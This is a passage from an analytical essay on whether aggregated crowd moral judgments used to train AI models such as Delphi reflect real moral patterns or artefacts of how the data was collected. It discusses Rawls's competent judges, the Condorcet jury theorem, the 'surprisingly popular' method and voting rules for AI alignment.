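The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, nearly everyone rejects choosing by gender when given an alternative, however the researchers phrase it, so the 87.7% who saved women mostly did so because they had no other option. The preference for the young weakens when people can refuse to choose, but 58.8% still saved the younger person when the alternative was a specific rule, so this preference seems to be partly real and partly an artefact of the format.

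High accuracy on held-out data could not have revealed this. A model trained on the forced choices would learn to save women and would correctly predict other people's forced choices, because the held-out answers have the same gap as the training answers. The same is true of Delphi, whose test items came from the same datasets as its training items. Learning a flaw in how those datasets were built would raise its score as easily as learning a real moral pattern.

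### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models why they had reached their verdicts. On some items, raters could tick any of ten moral principles, including avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters as the number of principles both ticked, divided by the number that at least one ticked. If one ticks harm and respect and the other ticks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3.

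| Reasons compared | Two people | Two of the three leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last two rows give the share of pairs that picked the same single reason, and the last column also includes four smaller open models.

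The difference between people and models is clearest in how they judge excuses. In one item, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all such items, people's most common answer was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named a principle in these cases, they most often named keeping promises, which the models seldom mentioned.

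Someone who rejects the excuse because it is irrelevant would also reject a new excuse that is innocent but irrelevant, such as "No because I like this car." A system that rejects the first excuse because of the theft might accept the new one.

The study's title slightly overstates its results. On everyday wrongs, the overlap between people and models was 0.35, not far below the 0.42 between one person and another. Some of the gap may come from how people and models understood the categories. The toll-booth excuse, for example, is both irrelevant and a confession of wrongdoing, but the form allowed only one of these answers. All five annotators had a Central European background. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. The consistent preference for "morally wrong" is stronger evidence than the overlap scores, because random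 differences between raters would not all point the same way.

### Tests for artefacts

These studies amount to a set of tests for telling a moral pattern from an artefact. Each one changes something that should not matter if the model has learned people's moral views, or something that should:

| Test | What it can expose | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | Memorised cases | Delphi followed the direction of people's judgments on 259 composed cases; three of six later models fell behind the public on new, cluttered ones |
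| Rewording | Reliance on particular words | "Should have" cut Delphi's human-rights errors from 1.3% to 0.2%; rewording reversed other models' verdicts in 2022 |
| Changed answer format | Preferences created by the options | The preference for saving women almost vanished; the one for saving the young partly survived |
| Different population | Local norms presented as general ones | Models understated the differences between 90 societies |
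| Matching reasons | Agreement by coincidence | Models gave somewhat different reasons from people, most clearly about excuses |
| Shuffled answers or surface features | Scores that need no moral pattern | Not among the comparisons in the 2025 Delphi paper |

For a shuffled baseline, researchers randomly reassign the answers among the items and train the same model on the result. The model can then learn only how common each answer is. If 65% of the answers are "wrong", it should score about 65%, and a much higher score would suggest that test items had leaked into the training data. Shuffling can also test agreement on reasons. Harm made up 41% of the principles that people ticked for everyday wrongs and 35% of those that the leading models ticked, so a person and a model would often both tick it even for different items. Shuffling the items would show how much of the 0.35 overlap arises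 this way.

A surface-feature baseline is a simple model, such as one that counts words and ignores their order. If it predicted 85% of the Norm Bank's held-out labels, only about eight points of Delphi's 93% would be evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. If it predicted 65%, the case for a deeper pattern would be much stronger. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi only with other language models, which can use the same surface clues. A similarly simple baseline has already been informative on moral data, where counts of how often each contributor used each label did about as well as the biases a model had learned for each contributor.

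The results in the table come from different models and different questions, so they cannot be combined to judge any one system. A model could pass the test of new situations and fail the test of a new population, as recent models appear to do with everyday norms. Running all six tests on Delphi would take fairly little effort, since its code, its trained models and the Norm Bank are open to researchers. The baselines need only computing time, while the changed formats and new populations would require collecting new judgments from people.

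## Is agreement evidence of what is right?

A model could pass every test for artefacts and still predict only what people think is right. Two well-known arguments suggest that what people agree on is also likely to be right. The philosopher John Rawls based his on the quality of the judges, while the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet based his on how many judges there are.

### Rawls's competent judges

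Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests. His method starts from judgments about particular cases and works back to principles that would produce them. Only competent judges count, and a competent judge must

- have at least normal intelligence
- know ordinary facts about the world and the facts of the case
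- be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and allowing for one's own biases
- be able to imagine each of the interests at stake as if it were their own.

Rawls deliberately left people's verdicts out of this list. He wanted to count competent judges' use of a principle as a reason to accept it, which would be circular if he had chosen the judges because they followed it. Dawid and Skene's model and its successors estimate contributors' competence from their agreement with each other, so agreement among the highest-rated contributors is no further evidence that they are right.

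Rawls also restricted which judgments count. Neither of the two large moral datasets meets all his conditions for a "considered judgment":

| Condition | Moral Machine | Scruples |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or lose | Met | Usually met |
| The case is a real conflict of interests | Not met | Usually met |
| The case is of a familiar kind (preferred, not required) | Not met | Usually met |
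| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone involved has had a say | Not met | Not met, since only the storyteller speaks |
| The judge feels certain | Not asked | Not asked |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Met for some contrasts at most | Varies by story |
| The judge is not consciously applying an ethical theory | Unknown | Unknown |

Under his consistency condition, Rawls discards all judgments on a case if, for example, a third of competent judges decide it one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest cannot decide. He thinks it unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. His method therefore starts from cases on which they already agree, so it can't count their agreement on those cases as a discovery.

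What the method can discover is a set of principles. They must be few, simple and in ordinary language, so that any competent person who applied them would reach the same verdicts. (Jiang and colleagues appealed to this paper in support of Delphi, but nobody could apply Delphi's 11 billion parameters by hand.) Rawls gives four tests for such principles:

1. They reproduce the considered judgments of many competent judges on many kinds of case.
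2. Competent judges come to accept them after open discussion.
3. They settle cases that had puzzled or divided people, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
4. When a principle conflicts with some considered judgments, people conclude that the judgments were mistaken.

Rawls illustrates the fourth test with blame. People often condemn someone for a trait the person could not have changed by choice. When somebody points out that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many withdraw the blame.

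The first test supports the principles because, as Rawls says, individual leanings tend to cancel out over many judges and cases. A bias that all the judges share doesn't cancel out. The other tests can expose a shared bias, but only if somebody points it out and persuades the judges. All four tests ultimately rely on what competent judges accept, so the argument works only if intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and sympathy make people better at telling right from wrong. Rawls himself says that his method is a likely way to find out what is right if people have a capacity for knowing it.

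### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's argument requires much less of each judge. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that n judges (an odd number) each answer correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With 101 judges who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such judges, it is right about 99.9% of the time.

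If each judge is slightly worse than chance, the same arithmetic makes the majority even worse. When each is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. The votes do not show whether the judges are better or worse than chance, just as Dawid and Skene's model fits the answers equally well with every label reversed. Researchers can check a crowd against known answers on factual questions, but on moral questions they need some other reason to think that people do better than chance. Such a reason is hard to find when most of the judges benefit from the practice they are judging.

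Independence is also hard to justify. If the correlation between any two judges' correctness is ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 judges count for about nine, and a majority of nine independent judges who are each right 55% of the time is right only about 62% of the time. Adding judges hardly helps, because even a million would count for fewer than ten.

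Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops people from influencing one another but doesn't remove common causes, such as shared evidence, language and habits of thought. Contributors who judge a Reddit dispute have all read the same one-sided story, and most probably grew up with similar norms.

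The encyclopedia describes a more realistic theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, that allows for common causes. Judges tend to be right on some questions, but on others misleading evidence makes each of them more likely to be wrong. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on seven-tenths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. As the crowd grows, its majority is right on nearly all of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its overall accuracy approaches but never exceeds 70%, even though the correlation between two judges is only about 0.03.

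A very large crowd would split about 60 to 40 on both kinds of question, so a user can't tell from the size of the majority which verdicts are wrong. The majority's verdict is still evidence, because it is right more often than the average judge, who is right 54% of the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumption that judges are independent is in tension with the assumption that they are competent. Judges' errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all of them. Some of those shared circumstances will be misleading, and then the judges are no better than chance. Discussion makes people's judgments less independent by giving them the same sources, but it usually makes each person better informed. For a one-sided Reddit story, hearing from the other person would probably help more than recruiting another hundred readers.

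### What "right" means

Jury theorems assume that each question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Views of morality differ on what it means for a moral question to have such an answer.

According to **moral realism**, some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, people who agree on a moral judgment are like witnesses whose accounts match. Their agreement supports the judgment, but they can all be mistaken.

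According to a simple form of **relativism**, an act is wrong in a society if most of its members reject it. A representative sample of their judgments is then good evidence of what is wrong in that society, just as an opinion poll is evidence of public opinion. The respondents don't need to be better than chance at detecting a moral truth that is independent of their opinions. Cultural consensus theory similarly defines correct answers by what members of a culture agree on. But this form of relativism implies that someone who opposes a practice most of their society accepts, as early opponents of slavery did, is mistaken by definition.

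According to **constructivism**, what is right is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were informed and impartial. Actual agreement is evidence of this only to the extent that people answered under similar conditions. A considered judgment in Rawls's sense would be strong evidence, much stronger than a quick click on a website.

According to the encyclopedia, jury theorems can also apply to constructed moral facts, if those facts are constructed before the vote. If "right" means whatever this vote produces, the majority cannot be wrong, but its verdict isn't evidence of what is right. If moral judgments only express attitudes, as some philosophers think, there is no correct answer for a majority to find.

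### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A majority can be wrong because only a few people have the evidence that would settle the question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that can select the informed minority's answer. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

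Most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would say "yes" if it were. People know these two figures but not which one applies, so their predictions lie somewhere in between. If the average prediction for "yes" is 75%, then "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted (60%) and "no" gets more (40% instead of 25%), so the method selects "no".

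Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The artwork questions show how a shared assumption can make a majority vote less accurate than the average voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

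None of the questions was moral, but the method might help where a moral verdict depends on a fact that few people have noticed. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says the method assumes that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. The Reddit dispute about the slammed door may have been such a case. If the commenters who noticed that the caller was autistic expected most others to miss it, their verdict could have been surprisingly popular.

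The method can go badly wrong when people have the same facts but different values. Suppose that 30% of contributors think it acceptable to refuse to rent to an ethnic minority, but that contributors on average predict 15%, because people seldom admit to this view. The method would select "acceptable" because the view is more common than people realise, even though the 30% have no evidence that the others lack.

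The method's guarantee also requires people to know roughly how the votes would divide if each answer were correct. On whether eating meat is wrong, for example, they would have to estimate how many people would call it wrong if it were, and how many would if it were not. A moral realist can make sense of these questions, though hardly anyone could answer them. A relativist who takes the majority view to be right would think it a mistake to use a method that can overrule the majority. Anyone who uses the method on moral questions therefore assumes there is a moral truth that a minority might know even when the majority is wrong.

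### Aggregation as a fair procedure

People who disagree about right and wrong still have to live with the same driverless cars and rules for allocating kidneys. One can therefore defend combining their judgments as a fair way to decide, without claiming that it finds the truth. On this view, someone who loses a fair vote has a reason to accept the result but not to change their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe AI alignment partly in these terms, as a search for fair principles for taking account of the different values people hold.

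*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for using voting theory when people's feedback conflicts. Voting theory should make a system fairer to more people, more accurate on questions of truthfulness, and more widely accepted. Only the second reason concerns truth, and it is about factual rather than moral truth. The other two would hold even if there were no moral truth.

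A fair procedure needs a fair choice of participants. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of the people a system affects, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Others would have to speak for small children and animals. By this standard, visitors to a viral website have no authority to decide for everyone else, however many there are.

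Fairness to the participants does not determine the result either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under instant run-off voting, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Under the Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked pairs method breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so B wins. All three rules treat the 23 people alike, so the losers could reasonably ask why the project chose its rule. The project can answer more easily if it announced the rule, or let people agree on it, before anyone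 knew who would benefit.

A fair vote can also produce an unjust result, such as taking a basic right away from a minority. Defenders of fair procedures usually accept that some rights should limit what a vote can decide, but then they have to justify those rights in some other way.

The Moral Machine team makes a smaller claim that is easier to defend. In Behavioral Scientist, they give public judgments a "modest yet valuable" role as information for policymakers, not as instructions for engineers to program into cars. They argue that even wise and well-meaning experts need a way to find out what the public wants, and that polls and public consultations leave gaps. Experts who reject a popular preference, as the German commission did on age, still have to anticipate the public's reaction and explain their decision.

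Most of the objections to the stronger claims don't apply to this one, because it treats the judgments only as evidence of what people will accept. But the judgments still have to reflect people's views. A policymaker who relied on the original dilemmas would have expected the public to want cars to save women before men, but hardly anyone wanted this when they could say otherwise.

### Three kinds of aggregation

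Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, doubt that counting people's views lets designers avoid ethical theory. They distinguish three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- **Combining values** means weighing the considerations that bear on one decision, such as privacy and public information.
- **Combining uncertain theories** means allowing for doubt about which moral theory is correct, or about the facts.
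- **Combining people** means turning different people's preferences or judgments into one choice.

Their example of the first task is a program that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects children but suppresses a historical document, so it has one point in its favour and one against. Keeping it has two points in its favour, because the photograph is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, because it shows a naked child. Which options are permissible depends on the rule for combining these points. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, only keeping the post is permissible. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

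The second and third tasks can also lead to different decisions. Suppose keeping the photograph is worth 2 and removing it 0 under one theory, while keeping it is worth −4 and removing it 1 under another. Someone who is 60% confident in the first theory and 40% in the second could weight each value by their confidence in the theory and add the results. Keeping the photograph then scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 and removing it scores 0.4, so the program should remove it. If instead 60% of people hold the first theory and 40% hold the second, a majority votes to keep it. The results differ because only the sum takes into account how much is at stake under each theory. But the sum also assumes that the two theories' values are on the same scale, which is often impossible to establish.

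Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's views moves the moral decision elsewhere without removing it. Designers still decide who takes part, what to ask, how to record the answers, which rule to apply and what to leave out of the vote. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude pictures, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that a vote among all users would violate that person's autonomy.

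The evidence on voting rules and answer formats supports Baum and Slavkovik, and List and Pettit's theorem means designers must give up at least one attractive condition whichever rule they choose. Moving the decision from the case to the voting rule can still be progress, because people who will never agree about a case may agree on how to settle it, and a voting rule is easier to inspect and replace than a moral assumption hidden in a trained model. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state and defend these choices and leave them open to challenge, but they do not reject voting.

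### When every theory agrees

Even unanimous agreement may not settle what is right. The weak Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must also place it higher. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, apply this principle to moral theories instead of people and describe a case in which they think it should be overridden.

Szabo and Modgil compare two theories using the example of a small firefighting robot that can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot always calculates the consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows established rules, such as saving lives where possible, and calculates only when no rule covers the case. Under both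 theories, the robot should save the left room, because it predicts that the blockade will last and that many patients will need the insulin.

The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the shares of people who support them. The robot's computing power is too limited for reliable predictions, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever it depends on such a calculation. For each room, they then rescale the two weights to add up to 1:

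| | Value of left room | Weight | Value of right room | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The reduction applies to every rule except the two-level theory's rule for the right room, so that theory gets most of the weight there. The right room wins, even though both theories rate the left room higher.

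Szabo and Modgil compare this violation to Simpson's paradox. Women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university and still have a lower rate overall, if they apply more often than men to the departments that reject most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation reveals a weakness in methods that ignore context, and is not necessarily a fault in their own method.

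Their calculation is less convincing than the general point. It compares the rooms using different weights, and the left room would win with any single set of weights. The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values leaves that theory preferring the left room by the same amount, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The reversal is therefore meaningful only if the two theories share an absolute scale. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that robots should adjust weights in this way.

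The example does give a good reason to distrust some unanimous verdicts. Both theories favour the left room because they rely on the same doubtful prediction about the blockade, so if the prediction is wrong, both are wrong. The direct remedy would be to correct the prediction, and the theories might then favour the patient. Contributors may likewise all agree about a simplified dilemma only because they are all missing the same detail.

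### Judgments that people can revise

Rawls's fourth test points to a way to use people's judgments without treating them as final. We compare judgments about cases with general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure on reflection until they fit together. Rawls later called this fit reflective equilibrium. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* traces how his method changed after 1951, from treating some judgments as a foundation towards looking for coherence among all of them.

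In a rough example from the Moral Machine data, visitors tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but indicated on a slider that status should not count. Reflective equilibrium would require asking them about the conflict, and many would probably withdraw their choices in the dilemmas, as people withdraw blame in Rawls's example. That would be a reason to trust the principle over the choices that contradict it.

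Critics of Rawls, including R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, object that judgments people feel sure of may be prejudices. A community of racists, for example, could bring its principles and judgments into perfect agreement. The requirement to imagine other people's interests as one's own would rule out many such communities, but it is itself a moral standard that a racist could reject.

In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls by arguing that ethics, like science, is objective if it has a rational procedure for justifying its principles, and that any such justification must at some point appeal to a moral consensus. Rawls had similarly compared moral principles to the rules of scientific reasoning, which people also test against their judgments of what the evidence supports. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because even a new case tests a moral principle only against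 what people judge on reflection. A failed eclipse prediction, by contrast, counts against a scientific theory whatever scientists think of it. O'Neil also accepts that different societies might end up with conflicting but equally valid sets of judgments, though he thinks this unlikely.

Reflective equilibrium therefore gives people better reasons for their views without guaranteeing that they will agree or be right. A solver can make a set of answers consistent by overruling some of them, but this doesn't make any contributor reconsider. To use reflective equilibrium, a crowd-sourcing project would have to go back to its contributors with the conflicts it found and the principles that might explain them, and ask which judgments or principles they would give up and why. It would also have to withhold each side's arguments from some contributors at first, because if people change their minds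 only after hearing what everyone else thinks, their agreement could come from good arguments or from a wish to fit in.
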